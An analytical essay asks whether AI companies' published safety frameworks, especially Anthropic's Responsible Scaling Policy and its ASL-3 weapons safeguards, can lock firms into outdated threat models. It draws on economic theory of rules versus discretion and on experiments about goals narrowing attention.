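# Can Precommitted AI Safety Policies Lock Organizations into Outdated Threat Models?

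## How AI companies commit to safety measures in advance

A safety framework is a company's published policy for finding and limiting severe risks from its most capable AI models. In it, the company lists the dangers it will test for, such as a chatbot that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, and states what it will do if a model turns out to have such an ability. This is a form of precommitment, a promise that limits one's later choices. It makes it harder for the company to make excuses when a profitable model proves dangerous. But the framework also reflects the company's view of the dangers at the time of writing. AI has changed fast enough since 2023 that such a view can become outdated, and a company that follows an old framework may keep spending staff time, money and tests on the risks that mattered when it was written.

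Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The idea came out of work at METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the general case for such policies. OpenAI published a framework in December, and Google DeepMind did so in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published by December 2025, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the same number. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mistral AI and Zhipu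 AI were among the signatories that had published no framework.

All twelve policies in METR's comparison describe safeguards on release and a way to update the policy, but only nine set capability thresholds and only eight include conditions for halting development. The dangers that appear most often are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research.

### Planning for risks that had not arrived

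In autumn 2023, language models were little more than chat interfaces. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy it wrote then as an attempt to address risks that did not yet exist but could emerge quickly. A company that waits for a risk to appear has to design its safeguards when it has a finished product ready to sell and rivals close behind. Writing the rules early lets the company decide on safeguards before it faces that pressure.

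AI companies usually commit to safety measures in advance through if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the company will delay release or development until they are. The conditional form is politically attractive because people who expect the dangerous ability next year can sign the same promise as people who think it will never come. The doubters expect the promise to require little beyond testing. METR made the same argument to those who wanted a moratorium and those who thought it was too early to worry.

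Anthropic also hoped that the policy would work as an internal forcing function, a public goal or rule that makes an organization do work it would otherwise put off. The Carnegie Endowment primer offers some evidence that it did, quoting the company as saying that its security, red-teaming and other teams had to increase hiring sharply to have safeguards ready in time. But a company that hires to meet a threshold is hiring for the danger that threshold describes, so the forcing function could also make the commitment hard to abandon.

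The companies that wrote the first frameworks expected them to become outdated. Anthropic compared writing its framework to building an airplane in flight. It defined only the next level of safeguards and promised to define each further level before its models reached the one below. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called its thresholds speculative and promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", meaning catastrophic risks that it did not yet list.

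### One commitment from start to finish

Anthropic's promise about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons is the best-documented if-then commitment that a company has triggered.

A safety commitment starts from a threat model, an account of who or what could cause a harm, by what route, and what an AI model would add. In Anthropic's threat model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a person with a basic technical education, perhaps an undergraduate science degree, gets the know-how to make a weapon from the AI model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the work as skilled, prone to failure and often held up at one or more bottleneck steps, so the help that matters comes through many exchanges over a long time. A single fact, such as the formula for sarin, falls outside the threat model. Anthropic's *Why do we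 take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two main reasons for putting biological weapons ahead of the other three kinds. A virus can spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have lowered material barriers that once offered some protection.

A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic defined it loosely, as a substantial increase in the risk of deliberately caused catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) narrowed it to the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. According to an appendix, the test is how much further would-be attackers with funding, up to a year to spend and no specialist knowledge would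 get with full access to the model than with the online resources of 2023.

The same text requires the full set of tests once a model is notably more capable than the last one tested this way, or after six months of accumulated improvements in how people train and prompt it. Testers use versions without safety training, because an attacker might bypass that training, or remove it after stealing the model. They must then show that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold. If they cannot, the company must treat the model as if it had reached it.

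Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model that Anthropic put under the stronger safeguards. In its system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, Anthropic describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had the internet, and another group also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte gave the internet group an average score of 25% and the Claude group 63%, each with a margin of 13 points, for a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic's threat analysis treated a ratio of 2.8 or less as acceptable and one of 5 or more as a significant additional risk. Although the result was below the lower threshold and every participant's plan still contained critical failures, Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the danger. This seems fair given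 how small the groups were.

The other tests gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks, Opus 4 scored 83% and 72% with five attempts. A score under 50% would have cleared the model, and one over 80% would have counted against it. On 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat the experts on 17, one fewer than the previous model and well short of the 27 that would have caused concern.

The safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), cover deployment and security. The deployment safeguards must make the model robust against persistent attempts to misuse the ability in question. Their main component is a set of classifiers, separate language models that read the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of harmful content. Anthropic also pays outsiders who report "universal jailbreaks", prompting methods that reliably defeat the protections. The security safeguards protect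 the model's weights, the trained numbers that a thief could use to run the model elsewhere without restrictions. Anthropic reports more than 100 new security controls, including a rule that a second person must approve any access to the weights. In its policy, Anthropic had expected the standard to require 5–10% of employees to work on security, and the share was 5.2% at activation.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company wanted to develop and refine the protections before they became necessary, and that it could remove them if further tests showed the model didn't need them. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic ran no chemical weapons tests of its own and relied on analysis by British and American government institutes.

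### The parts of a commitment

The weapons case shows how many separate things a company can fix in advance.

| Part | What Anthropic fixed for weapons by May 2025 | How it can go out of date |
|---|---|---|
| List of risks | CBRN weapons, next to automated AI research | A danger outside the list becomes the pressing one |
| Threshold | Significant help to people with basic technical training, compared with 2023 resources | The baseline recedes, or the danger comes from more skilled users |
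| Test | Trials and question sets with cut-off scores | Models outgrow the test |
| Safeguard | The ASL-3 deployment and security standards | Attackers change their methods, or better defences appear |
| Point of application | Security before further training; deployment safeguards before use by customers or staff | The harm moves to an earlier stage than the rule covers |
| Procedure | The chief executive and a designated officer decide, then inform the board | New models arrive faster than the process can finish |

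Any of these can fail while the others still work. Anthropic's tests included virology questions with images, on which human experts averaged 22.1%. The company used that score as the cut-off, and by May 2025 even the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had exceeded it. Anthropic declared the test saturated but did not change the threshold it was used to assess. The threshold itself failed for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. The 2023 policy made early signs of this ability a trigger for ASL-3. By 2024 Anthropic had concluded that the ability, at the level it had first set, did not warrant such strong safeguards, and it turned the trigger into a checkpoint for further testing.

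Companies used their own judgment from the beginning in deciding which risks to list. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion as one of four categories, with its own scale from low to critical. Anthropic's 2024 policy mentioned persuasion only in a footnote, because the company did not yet understand it well enough to include it, and put cyberattacks on a watch list without setting a threshold.

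Companies also differ on when a commitment applies. In 2023, OpenAI said it would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was rated "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if the rating was "high" or lower. Under the stricter worked example in the Carnegie Endowment primer, a developer without adequate protection should not even store a model that has the dangerous ability. A rule that applies only at release does not address harm from a stolen model or from use inside the company.

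A company may leave part of its safety policy open. In its 2024 revision, Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance, because fixed tests could miss new risks and the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to approve each version. It kept the threshold and asked its staff to make a reasoned case that a model fell short of it. This lets Anthropic update its tests as models change, but gives outsiders less to check the company against.

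### How firmly the promises bind

The promises are voluntary. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still describes the policy as a voluntary framework. Under the 2024 text, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. The company must publish a new version before it takes effect and record what changed. The text gives no regulator or other outsider a veto.

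Anthropic's policy also contains an escape clause, which lets the company depart from a commitment under stated conditions. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. METR had suggested this kind of flexibility in 2023 because it was concerned that cautious developers would slow down while careless ones raced ahead.

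The remaining pressure on the company to keep its commitments is mostly reputational. Staff can report breaches anonymously, a third party reviews compliance with the main procedures about once a year, and anyone can compare successive versions of the policy. The 2024 policy includes no penalty for the company itself if it breaks those commitments. In a paragraph edited in October 2023 after reader feedback, METR said that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require safety frameworks by law.

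A board that can rewrite a safety commitment whenever it likes is not locked in by the wording. If old commitments do hold a company back, the cause is probably organizational or reputational, such as teams hired to address one threat, tests that took a year to build, or the embarrassment of appearing to back down.

### What counts as lock-in

Lock-in means that a commitment keeps an organization basing decisions on an old threat model after evidence against that model is available. An outdated policy that doesn't affect decisions is not lock-in.

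An outdated policy does not lock a company in if the company ignores it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the experts on the virology questions, and Anthropic still released it under its baseline protections, so that cut-off did not determine the safeguards. The 2023 wording about a substantial increase in catastrophic risk is vague enough to fit almost any new route to a weapon, so evidence could hardly contradict it, but it could hardly compel anyone to act either. When a company loosens a promise because keeping it was expensive, the commitment has failed to hold, which is close to the opposite of lock-in. This is hard to distinguish from honest correction, since a company will tend to describe both as learning. One way to tell them apart is to check whether the company had new information about the threat at the time, or only about the cost.

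Three questions help to separate lock-in from these other cases:

1. Did the framework omit or misdescribe a risk after evidence of it was available?
2. Did decisions or resources follow the framework and not the evidence?
3. Was revision late or costly because of the commitment?

Dated documents can usually show whether a framework left out a known risk. Where the money and staff went is harder to learn, because companies publish little about their budgets and researchers have to rely on insiders' testimony for the rest. Answering the question about revision requires guessing what the company would have done without any commitment, since a firm that neglected a risk under its framework might have neglected it anyway. A case counts as full lock-in only if the answer to all three questions is yes.

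One small case from Anthropic's early record comes close to this kind of lock-in, though it involved a testing schedule rather than a threat model. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a full round of tests at least every three months. A year later, the company reported that this had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods, and it lengthened the interval to six months.

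It is harder to tell whether lock-in explains the focus on biology in May 2025. The 2024 threshold named four kinds of weapon and Anthropic ran its own tests on only one, so the narrower focus did not come from the threshold, although the 2023 policy had already named biological weapons as the first area of effort. The uplift trial is evidence against lock-in, because Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards even though the result was within its own safety limit.

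## The theory of when a fixed rule beats later judgment

Economists have found reasons why it can make sense for a company to decide next year's safety measures now, even though it will know more about its models by then. Later research covers how much freedom a good rule should leave. Nearly all of this work concerns central banks, government budgets and household saving, and each result applies to an AI company only if the assumptions behind it hold for that company.

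### Reasons to bind oneself

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that the best available plan can become tempting to abandon once other people have acted on it. One of their examples is a flood plain. Suppose society is best off with no houses there, but dams are worth building once there are houses to protect. A government that always does what is best in the circumstances will then build the dams. People who foresee this build houses, and the government pays for dams that would otherwise have been unnecessary. If it could credibly rule out building them, rational people would live elsewhere.

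The background paper to their Nobel Prize (2004) in economics describes many policy decisions as subject to this problem, known as time inconsistency. The algebra needs only two periods. People make a choice x₁ in the first period and x₂ in the second, the government sets a policy π₂ in the second, and S is the welfare of society. When the second period arrives, x₁ lies in the past, so the government ignores the effect that π₂ had on it through people's expectations. It therefore leaves out this term:

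(∂x₁/∂π₂) × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁)

Choosing as one goes matches the best plan only if expected policy doesn't influence what people do beforehand, or if what they do beforehand makes no difference to society.

The policymaker in this argument is far-sighted and unselfish. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that the result holds even in a society of identical households, where nobody's goals conflict. People need only some idea of how the policymaker will respond to events, not a perfect prediction of policy.

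Staff at an AI company are in a similar position to the people who build on the flood plain. If they expect a strong model to go on sale with or without its safeguards, they have less reason to finish the safeguards on time. On the release date, the company then has to choose between a long delay and a waiver, and by then the waiver may be the better choice. The delay is even more expensive if customers and investors have planned around the date. If everyone expects the threshold to hold, staff have more reason to finish the safeguards in the months before release.

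The time-inconsistency argument doesn't extend to the threat model. Whether a chatbot can help an amateur grow a virus depends on the chatbot and on biology, not on what people expect the company's policy to be. Kydland and Prescott accept that choosing the best action at each moment works well in what they call games against nature. Time inconsistency is therefore a reason to fix in advance how much delay and expense a company will accept for safety, but not its beliefs about where the danger lies.

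Thomas Schelling had earlier described a different use for binding oneself, which is to influence an opponent. In an example from *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Paying more would now leave the buyer worse off than not buying, so a seller who knows about the bet can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

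The tactic works only if the commitment is irrevocable and the other side can see it. If the seller can reach the third party and pay for the buyer's release, the bet does little to help the buyer. A promise that rests on reputation works only if outsiders know both the original position and the final outcome. The tactic also risks stalemate, because the two parties may bind themselves to incompatible positions.

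Schelling's argument applies poorly to rival AI companies. The seller of the house gives way because a failed sale hurts both sides, whereas an AI company may gain customers when a competitor pauses. The argument applies better to partners or investors who press for an early release, since an executive can refuse by pointing to the published policy. Schelling's example is a purchasing agent who cannot exceed a maximum price because the board that set it cannot meet again for months. The boards of AI companies can meet next week, and as long as they can rewrite the policy, people who want an exception can ask them for one.

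### How much freedom to leave

Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) observe in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* that policymakers lose more by deviating from a stronger commitment, and that this is a key reason they hold back from making one. Full commitment is best only if no useful information will emerge later.

*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) works out the best compromise between committing in advance and choosing later for a person who expects both temptation and new information. The person divides money between spending now, c, and saving, k. Beforehand, they value the outcome at θU(c) + W(k), where θ measures how useful spending will turn out to be. When they choose, they maximize θU(c) + βW(k), with β below 1, so they give saving less weight than they did beforehand.

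Without temptation, the person should keep every option open. If an outsider could verify θ, a contract could set the right amount for each case, and the person would need no freedom to choose. The trade-off between a fixed rule and freedom to choose arises only when there is temptation and no outsider can verify θ.

The best commitment then always includes a minimum amount that the person must save. Under a fairly mild condition on how θ varies, the person should be free to choose any amount above it. The minimum is needed because a tempted person with a θ near the top of the range wants to spend more than their calmer earlier self would have approved under any circumstances, so letting them spend that much would only indulge the temptation. The minimum should be higher when the temptation is stronger.

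In their formula, the floor starts to bind when θ reaches β times the average of all θ above that point. If θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, the floor binds in about 27% of cases when β is 0.9 and in half of them when β is 0.8. The floor suits the average case among those it binds, so it is too strict for some, which make up a quarter of all cases when β is 0.8.

For an AI company, spending corresponds to releasing early and saving corresponds to keeping safeguards. Even the best floor will sometimes force the company to keep a safeguard it has good reason to drop. One such case doesn't show that the company wrote its policy badly, because a rule loose enough to avoid them all would also let the company drop safeguards when it was only tempted to.

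Both of the main premises hold reasonably well here. Companies are under commercial pressure, and they know things about their models that outsiders cannot easily check. Other premises are weaker:

- The range of possible needs has to be known and limited. Amador and colleagues show that if extreme needs are common enough, complete freedom can be best.
- The choice concerns a single quantity. Money saved for one purpose can usually serve another, but safeguards against biological weapons don't stop cyberattacks, and a floor under one of them may draw staff away from the other.
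- The person who sets the floor wants the right outcome. Amador and colleagues apply the same mathematics to people who ignore the effects of their choices on others, and there a planner who counts those effects sets the limit. A company writing its own policy will correct for temptations it recognizes in itself, but it has less reason to correct for harm that falls on the public.

A floor may also need penalties to back it up. In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov corrected two of the original results and showed that the best arrangement can include "money burning", which means wasting resources only to keep the person honest. AI companies' voluntary policies contain few penalties of this kind.

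### Escape clauses and who judges them

In 1992, Susanne Lohmann proposed another compromise, a strict rule with an escape clause. *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees* (Mihov and Sibert, 2002) summarizes the model. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does, but it keeps the power to overrule the banker and incurs a penalty if it does so. In normal times, overruling isn't worth the penalty, so the banker keeps inflation low. After a large shock, the threat to overrule becomes believable, so the banker gives way and, in equilibrium, the government never has to act on it.

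The penalty for overruling a central banker is meant to deter a government from doing so except in a real emergency. If the penalty is too low, the government will overrule the banker whenever an election is near, and if it is too high, the government won't do so even in an emergency. Mihov and Sibert consider it implausible that a government could set this penalty precisely and also choose exactly how strict its banker should be. They add that nobody can define the triggering event exactly. For example, British law lets the Treasury instruct the Bank of England in "extreme economic circumstances", and an opportunistic government could claim that an ordinary recession qualifies.

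*Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) suggests a remedy in which the party that wants an exception must prove its case. In its model, an agent who wants to spend too much may choose freely up to a limit, and may exceed it only after an audit confirms the need. If audits are cheap enough, this rule is the best possible. It allows justified exceptions and stops agents with modest needs from posing as desperate ones. When audits cost more, the best rule may audit only middling claims, but that requires a principal who will stick to decisions that look wasteful afterwards. If the principal won't, a limit with audited exceptions is again the best rule whenever auditing is worthwhile at all.

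Germany's budget rules moved in this direction. Until 2010 the government could exceed its limit during a "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium". Since then it has been able to do so only in a natural disaster or an unusual emergency outside its control, and only with parliamentary approval and a plan to pay down the excess.

An outside tester could probably check a company's claim that one of its tests has become too easy, but it would be much harder to check a claim that a rival is about to release something dangerous, the kind of condition in Anthropic's 2024 escape clause. The model also assumes that an audit reveals the truth perfectly, which tests for dangerous abilities often don't do. Anthropic's 2025 weapons trial gave a result below the company's limit, but the company was still unsure.

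Since the boards of AI companies can rewrite their policies, something other than the text has to deter departures from them. Lohmann (2003) argues in *Why Do Institutions Matter?* that institutions such as central banks, which governments create and could abolish, are binding only if an audience can punish a breach. What the audience understands matters as much as its power. When German unification gave France a good reason to abandon its exchange-rate peg, the government feared the reaction of French voters, who could not be expected to follow the argument. Germany's central bank regularly missed its money-supply targets but kept its reputation, because it explained each miss to a small group of experts who could tell a good excuse from a bad one.

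AI companies also face different audiences. Specialists read the appendices and can forgive a sensible change to a test, but they are few and can do a company only modest harm. The wider public could do more harm, but it will notice only simple things, such as the withdrawal of a promise to pause. If Lohmann is right, companies will find it easy to change technical details, even when they shouldn't, but will struggle to change a headline promise that needs changing. Lock-in is then most likely in the promises that are easiest to understand. Kydland and Prescott, by contrast, wanted rules to be simple so that everyone could see when a policymaker had broken one.

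### An illustrative model

A small calculation with hypothetical numbers can illustrate how the speed of change affects the choice between a rule and judgment.

Suppose there is an ideal level of safeguard that moves up or down at random each month, with variance s². A company's monthly loss is the square of the distance between its safeguards and the ideal, so a miss of 1 gives a loss of 1 and a miss of 3 gives a loss of 9. A company that relies on its judgment follows the ideal as it moves, but commercial pressure makes it always miss by a bias b, so its loss is b² a month.

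The alternative is a rule that the company resets to the ideal every T months, at a cost of c each time. Immediately after a reset the rule is exactly right. After t months the expected squared miss is s²t, which averages s²T/2 over the whole interval. Spreading the cost of revision over the same interval adds c/T, so the average monthly loss is

s²T/2 + c/T.

A longer interval increases the loss from drift and reduces the loss from revising. The total loss is smallest when the two are equal, at T = √(2c)/s, where it is s√(2c). The results below use b² = 9 and c = 8.

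| Variance of drift per month (s²) | Best interval | Loss from drift | Cost of revising | Total loss under the rule | Loss under judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 months | 4 | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 9 | 1.3 months | 6 | 6 | 12 | 9 |

When the world changes faster, the rule goes wrong sooner, but the company can make up for much of this by revising more often, since each revision removes the accumulated error. Judgment becomes the better choice only when keeping the rule accurate causes a larger loss than the bias in later judgment would. With these numbers, that happens when s² passes about 5, at which point the company would already be revising every seven or eight weeks.

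A company that keeps its old timetable reaches that point much earlier. If s² rises from 1 to 4 and the company still revises every four months, its loss is 10, which is higher than the loss under judgment. Revising every two months would have kept the rule's loss lower than judgment's. With one revision a year, judgment does better once s² exceeds about 1.4. In such a case the timetable is at fault, and giving up the rule would be the wrong response.

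Making the rule easier to revise also helps. If c falls from 8 to 2, the loss at s² = 9 drops from 12 to 6 and the rule is again the better choice. But Schelling and Lohmann both argue that people believe in a rule partly because it is hard to change, so a company that makes revision very easy may lose the benefit of having bound itself.

Mihov and Sibert reach a similar result using a different approach. In their model of a central bank, a fixed rule of zero inflation beats discretion when economic shocks vary little and does worse when they vary a lot. For a wide range of cases in between, they find that a committee whose members serve overlapping terms does better than either.

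### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that whoever resets the rule sets it at the ideal, without bias. If the reviser misses the ideal by r, the rule's loss rises by r². A reviser with the same bias as the person making release decisions adds 9 to the loss, and the rule then does worse than judgment at any speed of change. With a bias of 1, the rule still does much better than judgment at s² = 1 but only as well at s² = 4. A rule therefore helps only to the extent that its author is less tempted than the person it restrains. This is a serious problem for AI companies. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, for example, the chief executive both took part in release decisions and proposed changes to the policy.

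To address such problems, Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress could pass monetary and tax rules that take effect only two years later, so that legislators could not use them to deal with current troubles. For an AI company, the equivalent would be writing rules for models that nobody is yet waiting to sell. But a rule delayed by two years is two years out of date when it takes effect, which adds 24s² to the monthly loss. A delay that suits monetary policy could therefore ruin a safety framework if the ideal policy drifts faster in AI. At s² = 1, the total loss is 28, against 9 for judgment. If the ideal drifted a tenth as fast, the total would be 3.7 and the delay would be worth having.

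Repeated revision has another disadvantage when changes last, as they do in the illustration. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks* (Halac and Yared, 2014) compares the budget rule that is best from the outset with the one a government would choose afresh each period. If shocks are independent across periods, the two rules are the same. If shocks persist, then under the best long-run rule, heavy spending today leads to excessively loose limits tomorrow. Loose limits hurt a government most when its real needs are low, so the threat of them discourages it from exaggerating its needs. A government that redesigns its rule every period cannot make this threat. It is hard to imagine an AI company promising weaker safeguards next year as a punishment for weak ones now, so this loss is probably small in practice.

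Change may also come in jumps, for example when a new training method suddenly gives models an ability they lacked. Suppose s² is 9 because the ideal moves by 6 about once every four months and otherwise stays put. Revising on a fixed timetable still gives a loss of 12. Revising only after each jump gives a loss of 2, since the company makes one revision every four months and the rule is right the rest of the time. Judgment, at 9, is then no longer the best option. Reviews triggered by events are most valuable in this situation, but the company has to act quickly. Each month of delay in noticing and responding to a jump adds 9, so the advantage over judgment disappears after a little more than three weeks.

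Using squared losses assumes that the company can recover from every mistake, but no later revision can undo the theft of a model or an epidemic. If errors on the unsafe side are irreversible, the company should set its rule above its best estimate of the ideal. At s² = 1, with a reset every four months and no margin, there is a 50% chance just before each reset that the safeguards are too weak. A margin of 2 cuts that chance to 16% and adds 4 to the monthly loss, for a total of 8. Judgment has a monthly loss of 9 and, if the bias comes from commercial pressure, leaves the safeguards too weak all the time.

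Irreversible harm thus strengthens the case for a floor and suggests making safeguards easier to tighten than to loosen. It does not justify making the whole policy hard to change, since such harm may come from a danger the policy doesn't list. And if a company can only add safeguards, the old ones will keep using staff time after the reason for them is gone.

The hardest assumption to defend is that somebody notices the drift. Lohmann describes "deep uncertainty", in which people don't know which variables matter, let alone how likely each outcome is, and concludes that institutions need parts that are meant to break. She calls such a part a *Sollbruchstelle*, an engineering term for an easily replaced component that breaks under stress to protect the rest of the machine. One example would be a test that a company can retire without changing the threshold it checks.

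If nobody can see a new danger coming, however, judgment will miss it just as a rule will, and the comparison between them doesn't change. Unnoticed drift counts against the rule only if the rule is the reason nobody notices, perhaps because all the tests and specialists are assigned to dangers on the list. Even a small effect would matter, because the error builds up from one revision to the next. Suppose the rule keeps a company from seeing a tenth of the variance it would have seen using its judgment. The rule then starts to do worse than judgment after a little over four years at s² = 1 with a reset every four months, and after three and a half months at s² = 4 with a reset every two months.

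## Experiments on whether set goals narrow attention

If testing for the dangers listed in a safety framework makes people less likely to notice others, gaps in the framework could go unnoticed. Psychologists have proposed that knowing exactly what to look for leaves a person with less attention for everything else, because attention is limited.

The same focus makes people better at the assigned task. Strayer, Robison and Unsworth (2023) measured this benefit in three experiments on sustained attention. In the first, a specific goal reduced the number of very long response times, which suggest lapses in attention, although people's minds wandered just as much. In the second, the researchers made the goal harder as the session went on. Response times stayed stable, while a control group's grew longer. The third, held in person, largely repeated the result. This is the forcing function at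 a small scale, but response times on the assigned task don't measure what people overlooked elsewhere.

### What people miss when they search

*Task Revision* (Barry Staw and Richard Boettger, 1990) tested whether set goals narrow attention. In the main experiment, as described in *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009), students proofread a paragraph that was supposedly going into a brochure for the business college. It contained grammatical mistakes and blatant errors of content. Some students were given an explicit goal of correcting either the grammar or the content, and others were told only to do their best. Those told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds of error.

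This experiment comes closer to lock-in than most laboratory work because the assignment was inadequate. A student who fixed only the grammar did what the researchers asked and still left a brochure that the college shouldn't print. But the result doesn't show whether students missed a false claim or noticed it and decided that correcting it was somebody else's job. In a company, either would leave the same risk unattended. New reviewers would help if employees were missing the problem, and permission to report things outside their assignment would help if they were noticing it and leaving it alone.

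*The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), by Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe, provides clearer evidence of failing to see. In the study, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules, small lumps that may be cancer. Each had up to three minutes for each of five cases, and the last case included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 (83%) did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it. The gorilla was a reference to a 1999 experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris in which people counted basketball passes in a video. Across all versions of that experiment, 46% of 192 viewers missed an unexpected figure walking through the game.

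With only 24 radiologists, the true rate of missing the gorilla could be from about 63% to 95%. More importantly, Drew and colleagues did not test a group of radiologists with a broader task, so we can't tell how many would have missed the gorilla with the broader task too. The gorilla was also not something radiologists look for in their work.

Lauren Williams, Drew and colleagues dealt with both problems in *The Invisible Breast Cancer* (2021). Fifty radiologists checked scans for lung cancer by searching for nodules. The final case also contained a 9.1-centimetre breast mass, which 66% missed, and enlarged lymph nodes, which 30% missed. In a follow-up study, 30 radiologists searched for a wider range of abnormalities, and 3% missed the mass and 10% the lymph nodes. Experience did not predict who would miss the cancer. Because the broader search was a separate study, differences between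 the two groups may explain some of the gap, but they seem unlikely to explain all of the 63-percentage-point difference for the breast mass.

The radiologists in the follow-up had a broader assignment but no special training in spotting breast masses on lung scans. If AI testers behave similarly, how much a framework narrows their attention depends heavily on how the company words their assignments, and the company could reduce the narrowing without giving up its thresholds.

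### The dispute over goal setting

Edwin Locke and Gary Latham are the best-known proponents of goal-setting theory, which holds that people perform better with specific, difficult goals than with vague or easy ones. According to Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Motivating Employees Through Goal Setting*, more than 1,000 studies support the theory, and scholars of organizational behaviour rated it the most important of 73 theories in their field.

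Ordóñez and colleagues accept that goals have benefits, but compare them to a prescription-strength drug that managers hand out as if it were harmless. They argue that the features that make goals work, specificity and difficulty, also cause the harm. They say that goals narrow attention, encourage risky choices and cheating, and hinder learning. Much of their case rests on company histories. Ford wanted to have a car on sale by 1970 that weighed under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000, and managers signed off on safety checks that nobody had performed. The resulting Pinto could catch fire when hit. Sears gave its car mechanics a sales quota of $147 an hour, and they charged customers for unnecessary repairs. Enron rewarded executives for revenue when it needed profit.

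Locke and Latham replied in *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* (2009). CBS News' *When Academics Go Wild* reports that they accused the critics of relying too much on anecdotes, and quotes their advice to "abandon their roles as reporters with an axe to grind". They pointed out that they had been among the first to warn practitioners of the dangers of setting goals. In earlier work they had listed ten pitfalls and a remedy for each, such as control systems to stop employees from cheating to meet a target. The critics had cited an experiment in which people with specific, difficult goals were more likely to overstate their results, and Locke and Latham asked whether this finding was typical.

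Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) conceded in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* that most experiments on goals had not found harmful side effects, which they attributed to study design. Most of these experiments use a simple task with one measure, such as the number of anagrams solved, which leaves people little chance to cheat or neglect anything else. This explanation seems right. A thousand studies that measured only the assigned task are strong evidence that goals improve performance on it, but they provide almost no evidence about effects outside it. The critics also accept that laboratory experiments are poor at measuring how strong an effect is in a real workplace, so their position supports looking for the harm more than any estimate of its size. Latham and Locke (2009), in *Science and Ethics*, continued the argument over what should count as evidence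 against goals.

The two camps also disagree about whether to blame goals in general or badly chosen ones. Enron's problem was mostly a badly chosen goal, since a profit goal would have guided executives better. Sears combined a quota with an opportunity to deceive customers who couldn't judge the repairs themselves. In the proofreading experiment, by contrast, correcting grammar and correcting content were both sensible goals for a brochure, yet students with either one did worse across the whole paragraph than students with no specific goal. Their attention narrowed because their specific goal covered only part of the job.

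One remedy is to set goals that cover the whole job, as the critics recommend in their "warning label" for managers, but they also cite evidence that this has limits. People with several goals tend to concentrate on one of them. In a stock-selection exercise where the quantity and quality goals were both difficult, participants sacrificed quality to meet the quantity goal. The critics suggest that goals which are easier to reach and measure attract more attention. Adding a danger to a safety framework may therefore achieve little if the company has a good test for biological weapons but only a general statement of intent for the new danger.

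Both camps accept that performance targets can suit unfamiliar, complex work poorly. In *Goals, Strategy Development, and Task Performance*, Earley, Connolly and Ekegren hypothesized that the usual benefit of specific, difficult goals disappears or reverses in novel tasks that people can approach in many ways. In the first of their three experiments, 34 students predicted the stock values of 100 companies from three cues, with either a specific, difficult goal or the instruction to do their best. Ordóñez and colleagues cite the paper, along with other studies, to argue that specific goals can hinder learning and worsen performance. They also mention an air traffic control simulation, described by Locke and Latham themselves, in which a performance goal interfered with learning. For such tasks, Locke and Latham recommend "learning goals", which direct people to find out how to do a task rather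 than to reach a set level of performance.

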